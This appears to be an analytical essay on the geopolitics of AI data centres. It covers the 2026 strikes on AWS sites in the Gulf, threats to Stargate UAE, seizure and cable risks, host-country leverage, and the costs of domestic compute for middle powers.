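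The drones seem to have destroyed few computers. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026), and a large data centre can hold thousands. Flooding from the fire-suppression system and cooling failures did much of the remaining damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines are exposed, so an attacker can shut down a data centre without hitting the server halls. The fences and guards that keep out spies and thieves do not stop such attacks.

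AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On the first day it expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. On 30 April it said that restoring normal operations in the Emirates would take several months. It also stopped billing customers there, having already waived about $150 million in charges for March.

Bahrain had a second disruption in late March. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed the disruption was linked to nearby drones but did not confirm whether they had damaged its buildings. AWS's public status page didn't list a new event, so w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) questioned whether this was a new attack or a continuation of the first outage. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond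 recovery*, dates the loss of a second Bahraini site to April and says it took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody else had confirmed this when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared, and the region was already down.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones (the separate sites that make up a region). It is still working on the other two Emirati zones and replacing damaged equipment. Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

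### Why Iran chose these buildings

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahraini site was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of this use. They may well not have, since Amazon's special regions for classified American work are in the United States. The banks' customers in Abu Dhabi did lose service.

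A host country can therefore become a target because of who owns the machines or who else uses them. An army's enemy might attack the French hospital's provider because it also serves that army, and the hospital wouldn't normally ask whether it does.

### Why the back-up sites failed together

AWS builds each region from at least three zones, usually many kilometres apart but within 100 km of each other. Each has its own power and cooling, so that a fire or a power failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail together is

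0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

An attacker who wants to stop the service will aim at all three. If *a* is the chance of an attack that disables every zone, and *p* the chance that one zone fails for ordinary reasons, the chance of losing all three is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*³

If *a* and *p* are both 1%, the risk is 1.0001%, about ten thousand times what it would be without an attacker. Almost all of it comes from the attack, so making each building more reliable would hardly change the total. Adding a fourth building nearby wouldn't help much either, unless the attacker couldn't reach it.

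Two of the three zones in the Emirates went down. Many databases keep three copies, one in each zone, and need two of them to confirm any change, so they can keep working after losing one zone but not two. If the zones had failed independently, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in 3,400. AWS said the damage in Bahrain also spread across multiple zones and exceeded what its design could withstand.

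The design protected against accidents, as Amazon intended. Customers were responsible for their own copies outside the region.

### Who could leave

Careem moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight. By September, AWS said, most customers had moved elsewhere, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS had suggested Europe as the best destination. The extra delay would have been tolerable for most customers, since a round trip between Abu Dhabi and London on Microsoft's network takes 118 milliseconds.

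The argument that location doesn't matter is most convincing for AI inference, which is easier to move than a bank's records. If a strike destroyed the hospital's data centre in Stockholm, the Paris server could send the next prompt to a copy of the model in Frankfurt. The hospital would lose only the conversations that the provider had stored nowhere else.

The other regions need spare chips, though. A provider with ten equal regions can absorb the loss of one only if it normally uses no more than 90% of its capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is, including for inference. In a shortage, the model may still be running but too overloaded to serve a customer whose contract doesn't guarantee capacity.

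Some customers may have had backups available but been unable to use them. Christian describes government agencies, banks and healthcare providers that had to wait for repairs because data residency rules forbade them to move data out of the country. Christian doesn't name a law or a customer, so it is hard to say how many were in this position. But AWS advised customers to choose a new region that suited their "data residency requirements", and for some customers no other region would have met those requirements.

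A rule that keeps data in the country protects it from some foreign governments, but it also puts every copy within range of the same missiles. A government could avoid most of this trade-off by allowing encrypted backups abroad as long as the customer holds the key, the arrangement European regulators accepted for stored data. A bank in Abu Dhabi that did this would need a second copy of the key somewhere safe, because it couldn't read the backup if the only key were destroyed along with the building.

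### Ukraine and Estonia

Ukrainian law required the government to keep certain data on servers in the country until parliament changed it on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft reported that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks targeted a government data centre. By then the government was moving its most important data to clouds abroad.

Amazon flew suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and the first ones reached Ukraine two days after the invasion began. By the summer, Amazon had helped ministries, universities and companies move more than 10 petabytes of data. Ukraine's largest bank, PrivatBank, moved its operations to the cloud in less than 45 days. Copying 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) over a 10 Gbit/s link would have taken 93 days, compared with 13 minutes for a one-terabyte AI model. A state therefore needs to start copying its records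 early, but it could still send a model abroad after an attack had begun.

Estonia took the same precaution in peacetime by keeping copies of state data in Luxembourg. Estonia has about 1.3 million people and a border with Russia, and the Soviet Union occupied it in 1940. In RAND's war games of 2014 and 2015, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours. The copies include Estonia's population, land and pension registers, so a government in exile could prove who its citizens were and what they owned even if an occupier altered the originals.

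Moving data abroad made Ukraine depend more on its allies. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images bought through an American government programme. It didn't cut off Ukraine's cloud services, but a president willing to take those steps could presumably try that too. Moving the data was still the right choice in 2022, because Russian missiles were a much more immediate danger than a change of policy in Washington. The Emirati banks would also have gained from moving data abroad. A second copy adds the most safety when it is in a country with different enemies, and ideally with a supplier from a different home country as well.

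### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening an AI data centre. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the video showed the site of Stargate UAE, a campus that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Iran would attack if the United States bombed Iranian power plants, as President Trump had threatened to do. According to TechSpot, the threat of "complete and utter annihilation" also covered energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. Days earlier the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets.

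Stargate UAE is designed to use 1 gigawatt and is expected to cost more than $30 billion. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that was originally meant to cover ten square miles of desert. The site is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

By September the Emirates was revising the plan. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carried the original Reuters report, in which six unnamed people described a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground, with air defences and blast-resistant concrete. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive military computers inside mountains. The first phase would probably go ahead with some extra protection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*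 (2026), and G42 said construction was on schedule. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. OpenAI had still not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Spreading computing over several data centres limits what a single strike can destroy, but the same enemy could still attack the other sites. It suits inference better than training, because chips in a training cluster exchange data with delays of microseconds, while a round trip between two sites 100 km apart takes at least 1 millisecond. Engineers would have to redesign a training run to spread it over several sites.

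The risk of attack can also cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the campus is worth $30 billion, a 1.5% annual risk of its destruction amounts to an average loss of $450 million a year, about as much as the electricity bill.

For the company, the risk of attack is partly just another cost, which gives some support to the view that location is a matter of logistics. But ordinary property insurance excludes war, and an analyst quoted by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility against a $5,000 drone. For the host country, an insurance payment cannot replace lost computing power in the middle of a war. Estimating the risk also means judging what Iran and the United States will do, which is a strategic question.

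### Taking the machines instead of destroying them

A host government or an invader may prefer to capture a data centre intact. Governments sometimes seize foreign companies' property in political disputes. In July 2023, for example, Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg by decree. An invader can also put captured equipment to use quickly. Within months of occupying the Ukrainian city of Kherson in 2022, Russian forces had rerouted its internet traffic through Russian networks.

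The owner of a seized data centre would immediately lose the chips and the service they ran. It could still withhold the decryption keys, so a closed model would stop working at the next restart unless the captor had already copied the weights from memory. Users elsewhere would switch to data centres in other regions, while users in the host country would have only what the captor could run.

Someone who seized a data centre with Nvidia chips could erase the disks and load an open-weight model, perhaps within days or weeks, if they had electricity, cooling and competent engineers. Nvidia's basic software is free to download and works without contacting the company, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch.

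Parts would run out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. If every fault permanently ruined a chip, 62% would still work after five years. The real share would probably be higher, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart and repair others with parts from broken machines. Specialised cooling pumps and network switches might cause more trouble, because one failure can stop many chips.

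Chip factories are much harder to capture in a useful state than AI data centres. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can reportedly disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invades. The machines also need frequent maintenance by ASML's engineers, whereas an AI data centre needs far less foreign help from day to day.

Seizing a data centre could yield a large number of chips. Stargate UAE is planned to open with 200 megawatts, enough to power 100,000 chips at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. That is more than a hundred times the 760 or so H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without an American licence, and the captured chips would be newer. They would be most useful for inference and for training models somewhat behind the best, because the captor couldn't buy better chips as they came out.

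A home country deciding where its companies may build data centres should therefore consider who might control the site in five years, as well as who controls it now. A user country that rents a few servers there has much less to lose from seizure, provided it keeps a copy of its data elsewhere.

### When a cable breaks

Customers who switched from the bombed regions to Europe depended on undersea cables for every request. Kahn reports that 17 cables pass through the Red Sea, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 there was fighting near both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Doug Madory of Kentik said he wasn't aware of both routes ever closing at once, and that closing both would be "a globally disruptive event".

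Undersea cables break often even in peacetime. The industry counts 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from anchors and fishing gear. The effect on a country depends on how many other routes it has.

| Where and when | What broke | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | Its only international cable, after a volcanic eruption | Almost no connection for five weeks |
| Taiwan's Matsu islands, February 2023 | Both cables to the main island | Slow backup radio links for about 50 days |
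| Red Sea, February 2024 | At least three cables | One operator estimated that a quarter of the traffic was affected |
| West Africa, March 2024 | Four cables | Connectivity in Ivory Coast fell to about 4% of normal |
| Baltic Sea, November 2024 | Two cables | 20–30% of measured paths became slower, with no clear rise in lost data |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | At least two cables, near Jeddah | Slower connections in India, Pakistan and the Emirates |

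In the September 2025 case, Microsoft warned that traffic between Asia and Europe through the Middle East might take longer. It rerouted the traffic and within a day no longer saw problems on its cloud. Some ordinary internet users had slow connections for longer because their providers had fewer alternatives.

The sea route from Mumbai to London is about 8,000 km longer around southern Africa than through the Red Sea. For a cable that followed the longer route, the extra distance would add only about 80 milliseconds to a signal's round trip.

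Congestion is the bigger problem. Suppose a country has three equal cables, each 60% full. If one breaks, the other two can carry all the traffic at 90% of their capacity. If two break, the traffic is 180% of the last cable's capacity, so only about 56% of it gets through. Ivory Coast lost several cables at once because they ran close together off its coast. Like the zones in the Emirates, the cables were meant to back each other up but were exposed to the same event.

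Text from a language model uses very little of this capacity. If 100,000 people each received 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the total would be 160 megabits per second, about what one good satellite dish can download. The data that services send with each token could multiply this tenfold or more, and images and voice need far more. Even so, a government that reserved satellite or radio links for hospitals and ministries could keep a distant model available to them during a cable cut. The largest satellite internet network, Starlink, is American, so for most countries relying on it would add another supplier that the US government could pressure.

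A domestic data centre can keep working without an international connection. A country like Tonga wouldn't need a large one, because about ten H100s can run a large open-weight model for a hospital and a few ministries. Germany has many international connections over land and sea, so it gains much less from being able to run AI without them.

Local machines can also depend on distant ones in ways their users don't expect. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted British banks and the country's tax authority, although Amazon has a region in London. Some of Amazon's worldwide services, including the one for changing users' permissions, relied on Virginia. A model hosted in Marseille might be unusable without a login server in Oregon or an encryption key service in Dublin. The operator can find these dependencies by disconnecting the site from the rest of the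 world for a day and seeing what stops working.

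## What a country gains by hosting data centres

Besides seeking protection from spies, sanctions and broken cables, a government that builds data centres at home may hope to tax them, influence the companies that use them, or train its own AI models. These three aims need very different amounts of computing power, and some need far more than most countries plan to build.

### Four thresholds

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Anton Leicht sorted the aims of hosting data centres into four thresholds. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes about "middle powers", countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada that have large economies but no leading AI developer.

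The lowest threshold is specialised inference, where a country runs a few services at home because they are too sensitive to send abroad, too important to interrupt or too dependent on a fast response. These include models that help manage a power grid or read intelligence files. The site can be small, but it needs strong security because it would be a prime target for spies and saboteurs.

A country that runs all its own inference needs enough chips for every chatbot, coding agent and business that uses AI. Leicht expects this to cost much more than importing it, since electricity and overheads cost more in most rich countries than in the Gulf. The government might have to subsidise the domestic service or force companies to use it. The country would still have to import new chips and models, so Leicht thinks the gain in sovereignty would be marginal.

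Narrow training means training specialised models, such as one trained on confidential factory data or one for an army that doesn't want outsiders to know how its systems make decisions. It might take less computing power than running all domestic inference but could require newer chips.

The highest threshold is frontier training, which means training models that compete with the best American ones. It takes enormous computing power and some of the world's best researchers. Leicht thought every newcomer had failed at it except perhaps Elon Musk's company xAI, which by June 2026 was renting computing power to Anthropic.

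Leicht doubted that most middle powers were on course to reach any of these thresholds. Typical projects aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips within two years, with few plans for security or training and no serious estimate of domestic demand. A government can't easily buy the chips first and choose a purpose later, because a secure site for state secrets and a cheap site for bulk inference need different buildings and often different chips.

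Leicht also warned that such countries would struggle to rent out their spare capacity at a profit. That warning looks weaker now. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the Carnegie study that ranked countries by how well they suit data centres, found that the cheapest on-demand price for one of Nvidia's GB200 chips was $10.50 an hour in May 2026. At such prices, even a data centre without a strategy can make money, but the profit goes to its owners, who may be foreign.

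### The price of frontier training

After the American government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. Leicht warns that the figures are rough, but they add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
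| 3 million chips, in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters on side, for instance with electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American laboratories | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Borrowed and rented computing until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
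| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht calls the second item "a package of bribes", and thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. They could afford $125 billion a year, but that is modest by the industry's standards. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies expected to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht told Tom Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

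The project would depend on the United States until it succeeded. Nvidia would have to supply the chips, and the American government could forbid the sale. The researchers would also need American coding agents until they had built their own. Leicht suggests that the allies threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocks the sale, but calls this a highly risky bet and doubts that the project will ever happen.

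Leicht rejects a cheaper "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the best models. The follower would fall too far behind if the United States locked its best models away, because it couldn't study them, and otherwise the allies could buy access to those models. But the brief suspension in June fits neither case, and a slightly older model is useful during a gap like that. Leicht's earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, suggested that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

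In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers start with a cheaper step, pooling the parts of the AI supply chain they control to bargain for access to American models. The Netherlands has tried bargaining alone, using ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, as leverage. It gained almost nothing because the United States could retaliate over security, finance and trade. A coalition might do better. If it fell apart, its members would have learned, before spending much money, that they couldn't have held together for a $500 billion project either.

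### The oil comparison

A country could also build more data centres than it needs and sell the spare capacity. Leicht calls such a country an AI oil state and sees four advantages for it. It could earn money by renting out chips. It could raise prices by restricting supply, perhaps by falsely claiming a shortage or a need for urgent repairs. In a confrontation between the United States and China, it could threaten to change sides and take its chips with it. And it could sell to a rich country that had neglected AI and suddenly needed it, as Qatar did with gas when Germany lost its Russian supply.

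Leicht makes a rough comparison with oil, where a major power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. The United Arab Emirates might reach 5–10% of the world's AI computing if everything went well. The EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects would together reach perhaps 2%.

Progress in the Emirates has so far fallen short of Leicht's best case, which was the equivalent of 2 million H100s by the end of 2026. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, builders have finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, and engineers are starting to test them. If the buildings hold 100,000 Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the campus will open with an eighth of the computing power in Leicht's best case.

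The full campus would come closer to the yardstick, with 5 gigawatts, or about 5% of the 100 gigawatts that AI data centres may use worldwide by 2030. But Chavez (2025) reports in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that a preliminary agreement allowed up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the Emirates, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there. If the campus followed the same split, Emirati companies would run about 1% of the world's AI computing.

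Countries can stockpile oil but not AI output. Most members of the International Energy Agency have to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which gives them time to respond to an embargo. A hospital can't collect AI answers in advance, because it doesn't know what it will need to ask. A cut in AI supply therefore hurts immediately, and an AI exporter might need a smaller market share than an oil exporter to do the same harm.

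A country can stockpile some of what it needs to run AI, such as the weights of an open model, and it can keep the software that AI has already written for it. The nearest equivalent to a strategic oil reserve is a data hall of idle chips, but chips become outdated within a few years, while oil stored in a salt cavern keeps its quality for decades.

Yew and colleagues also point out that oil companies had to go where the oil was and paid governments for access to it. By contrast, AI companies can produce their output in any country with chips and electricity, and they come to governments as sellers. If a computing exporter raises its prices, customers can move their work to another country once data centres there have spare capacity, and distance adds little delay. So the easier it is to run AI in other countries, the less power any one host has. Exporters would have the most leverage in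 a shortage, when no other country has spare capacity.

### What a host can demand

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government has more influence over a company that has sunk money into its territory than over one that serves the country from another continent. The government can tax the site, inspect it, and require the operator to take local partners or keep certain data in the country. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on AI chips, told Transformer in 2024 that the host also gains influence over safety rules, copyright and who may use the chips. In an emergency, the host government could ration the computing power or requisition the machines.

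Most companies would pay a good deal of extra tax before moving their chips to another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month. If a company needed six months to ship its chips and install them elsewhere, it would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue. It would also need an empty building with a power connection, which takes about two years to build in the fastest countries.

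But the host's advantage weakens as the chips age. Mining and oil companies often face what economists call an "obsolescing bargain". A company can demand good terms before it digs, but once it has paid for the mine, the host can raise taxes because the company can't move the mine. In an AI data centre, chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the initial cost, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner replaces the chips every four years. Each time, the company can install the new ones in another country. The host would keep the building and its power connection, which another tenant might want if power is scarce.

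Threats are also hard to repeat. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers diversify away from it. Suppose a country hosting 5% of the world's AI computing capacity seized the data centres on its soil, and the United States stopped selling it chips. If world capacity doubled every year, the country's share would fall to 2.5% after one year and about 0.3% after four, even if all its machines kept working.

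Few host countries can play American and Chinese companies off against each other. Richardson and colleagues found only five countries where both operated data centres: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

A government therefore gains most by bargaining before construction, and the best thing it can offer is help opening the site sooner. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late reduces its lifetime value by 5.5%, while a 5% change in revenue changes the value by about 8.5%. By that measure, a government that saved a company a year could ask for free use of about 3% of the site's capacity without leaving the company worse off. India has instead offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than $500 million to the owner of one such site.

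Hosting also has drawbacks, including water use. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that evaporative cooling in hot climates uses 1.8 to 3 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that the computers consume. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site, with about 417 megawatts going to the computers, would use between 6.6 and 11 billion litres a year.

### The American side of the bargain

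The United States has to decide how much of its companies' computing it wants under other governments' control. An August 2026 Brookings paper, which opened a nine-month research project on the question, identifies four risks: theft and sabotage, foreign law, dependency and physical attack. Saboteurs could secretly alter a model, and one building may contain so much of value that a single break-in would reduce America's lead. Dependency could give the host leverage, and the United States might also feel obliged to defend the site militarily. Brookings compares this dependency with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it doesn't expect AI data centres to become as concentrated. It also warns that walls, jammers and air defences may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

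Brookings is most concerned about sites where companies develop frontier models, which run inference for research as well as training. A training cluster can be far from users, but it is slow and expensive to replace, so a country that hosted several would have strong leverage over the United States. Brookings sees more reason to put customer inference abroad, because being close to users reduces delay. That benefit is small for most uses, but local data rules can require companies to run inference in the country anyway.

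Brookings therefore favours deciding by type of work and by country, with conditions attached. An American company might train its models in Texas and run finished copies in Abu Dhabi. It would still risk losing a copy of the weights, but an attack on the Abu Dhabi site wouldn't interrupt work on the next model. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely or serious each risk is, but plans to in later papers.

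Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, the Emirati AI company, includes such conditions. According to Chavez, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings. G42 agreed to check customers' identities to exclude Chinese customers, and disputes go to arbitration in London rather than to the Emirati courts. A committee from the two companies oversees the agreement. The much larger Stargate UAE project had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote.

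### The case for the Gulf

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its supporters had four main arguments:

- **Power.** American developers often wait years for a grid connection, while Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first.
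- **Capital.** Gulf governments have large investment funds and want income that doesn't depend on oil.
- **Speed.** Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates. It took 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.
- **Alignment.** If the Gulf built on American technology, it would be less likely to build on China's. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

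The argument from electricity supply has limits. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the Emirates' current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

At first, chips were a bigger obstacle than electricity. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the United States did not approve exports to G42 until November 2025, and then approved only enough chips for about 100 megawatts. By July 2026, only the first batch had arrived. The Straits Times reported that the Emirates had already promised to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

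On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export category as America's long-standing allies. G42 can now buy advanced chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Just Security found no new Emirati concessions on security or China in return, although officials had reportedly promised that American investors would eventually own most of G42.

The Emirates won this before it had many machines to bargain with, so its money and its support for the United States in the Iran war probably gave it more leverage than hosting did. The promise about G42 also suggests that a host may have to give up a lot, because majority American ownership of G42 would give Washington another claim over the data centres the company runs.

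Just Security warned that the July rule could let Chinese companies remotely use American chips in the Emirates. The November rule on remote access has reduced that risk.

### What the war changed

Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated how a war would affect the value of a data centre in the Emirates compared with one in the United States. The building costs in this table exclude computing equipment.

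| Scenario | Extra delay | Rise in building costs | War insurance, as a share of capital cost per year | Value compared with an American site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The insurance figures may be too low. The study cites one estimate that $100 million of cover cost $5 million after the fighting began, a nineteenfold increase. At 5% a year, the owner of a $5 billion, 100-megawatt site would pay $250 million annually to insure all of it, more than a tenth of the site's revenue. The price may well have fallen since, and an owner could insure only part of the site.

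The delay may, however, be shorter than the study assumed. Builders finished the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi about 19 months after the two presidents unveiled the project, although the machines are not yet running. The war has damaged the Gulf's reputation for safety, but its effect on how quickly the Gulf can build is less clear.

Gulf investors are also spreading their money across countries. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has put additional money into a data centre near Paris that Mistral will use. The Emirates would own part of that site without hosting it, and Iranian drones couldn't reach it.

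### A small site or enough for everyone?

Most middle powers can't copy the Emirates, and Leicht advises them to import most of their AI. *Import Imperatives* warns that a supplier might raise its prices, divert scarce computing power to other customers, or cut the country off completely. Contracts with several suppliers help with the first two risks. For a cut-off, Leicht recommends a small, highly secure domestic site for national security work and a fallback model from a trusted ally. Brookings' paper on middle powers likewise recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost.

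Consider a country with about 1% of the world's economic output, roughly the size of the Dutch economy, planning for 2030. Under the small plan, it builds one protected site for essential services and imports the rest of its inference. Under the large plan, it builds enough for all domestic inference and gives the essential part the same protection. A domestic company runs the machines in either case. The comparison uses these assumptions:

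| Quantity | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World demand for AI | 100 gigawatts | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The country's inference at its busiest hour | 500 megawatts | 1% of world demand, with half for inference (a guess) |
| Average inference | 50% of the busiest hour | A guess |
| Essential services | 2% of inference | A guess |
| Power per chip, with cooling | 2 kilowatts | *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* implies 1.5 to 2.3 for an H100 |
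| Cost per chip, with its share of the building | $95,000 | Leicht's figures for 3 million chips |
| Lifetime | 4 years for equipment (80% of the cost), 12 for the rest | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Electricity | $100 per megawatt-hour | A guess |
| Staff and repairs | 5% of the purchase price per year | A guess |
| Interest | 6% on half the purchase price | Rate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
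| Protection of the essential site | 50% on top of all its costs | A guess |
| Imported computing | $6 per chip-hour, averaged over four years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues start at $10 and expect prices to fall |

Each domestic chip then costs about $30,000 a year. Equipment accounts for $19,000 of this, staff and repairs for $4,750, interest for $2,850, electricity for $1,750 and the building for $1,600. The country pays for imported chips only when it uses them.

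| | Small plan | Large plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at home | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Power needed at home | 10 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Cost to build | $0.7 billion | $24 billion |
| Total cost per year | $6.7 billion, mostly for imports | $7.6 billion |
| Inference that survives a complete foreign cut-off | 2% | All of it, using open-weight models if necessary |

The large plan costs about $0.9 billion more a year, so on these figures Leicht is right that importing is cheaper, though not by much. The result depends heavily on how busy the domestic chips are. If average use rose above 57% of its level in the busiest hour, the large plan would be cheaper. At 30%, the small plan would cost only $4.1 billion a year.

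The price of imports matters just as much. In November, a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in Asia. If prices started at that level, the four-year average would be about $4.30, the small plan would cost $4.8 billion a year, and the gap would widen to $2.7 billion.

The extra cost of the large plan works like an insurance premium. Suppose a complete cut-off reduced the output of this $1.2 trillion economy by 5% for six months, a loss of $30 billion. Paying $0.9 billion a year to avoid it would be worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off were above 3% a year. If imports were cheaper, the chance would have to be above 9%. A country that buys from suppliers in several places should face a much lower risk than one that relies on American companies alone.

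The large plan would also take years to provide any protection. At Germany's pace, even a 100-megawatt site approved in December 2026 would not open until the middle of 2030. The site would be much less useful with an American operator, because Washington could order the operator to stop running it.

A government could also choose a middle option, a protected site five times as large that could handle 10% of domestic inference. This would add about $0.4 billion a year to the cost of the small plan. In a cut-off, the government would give that capacity to the users who needed it most, so the site would probably prevent much more than 10% of the damage.
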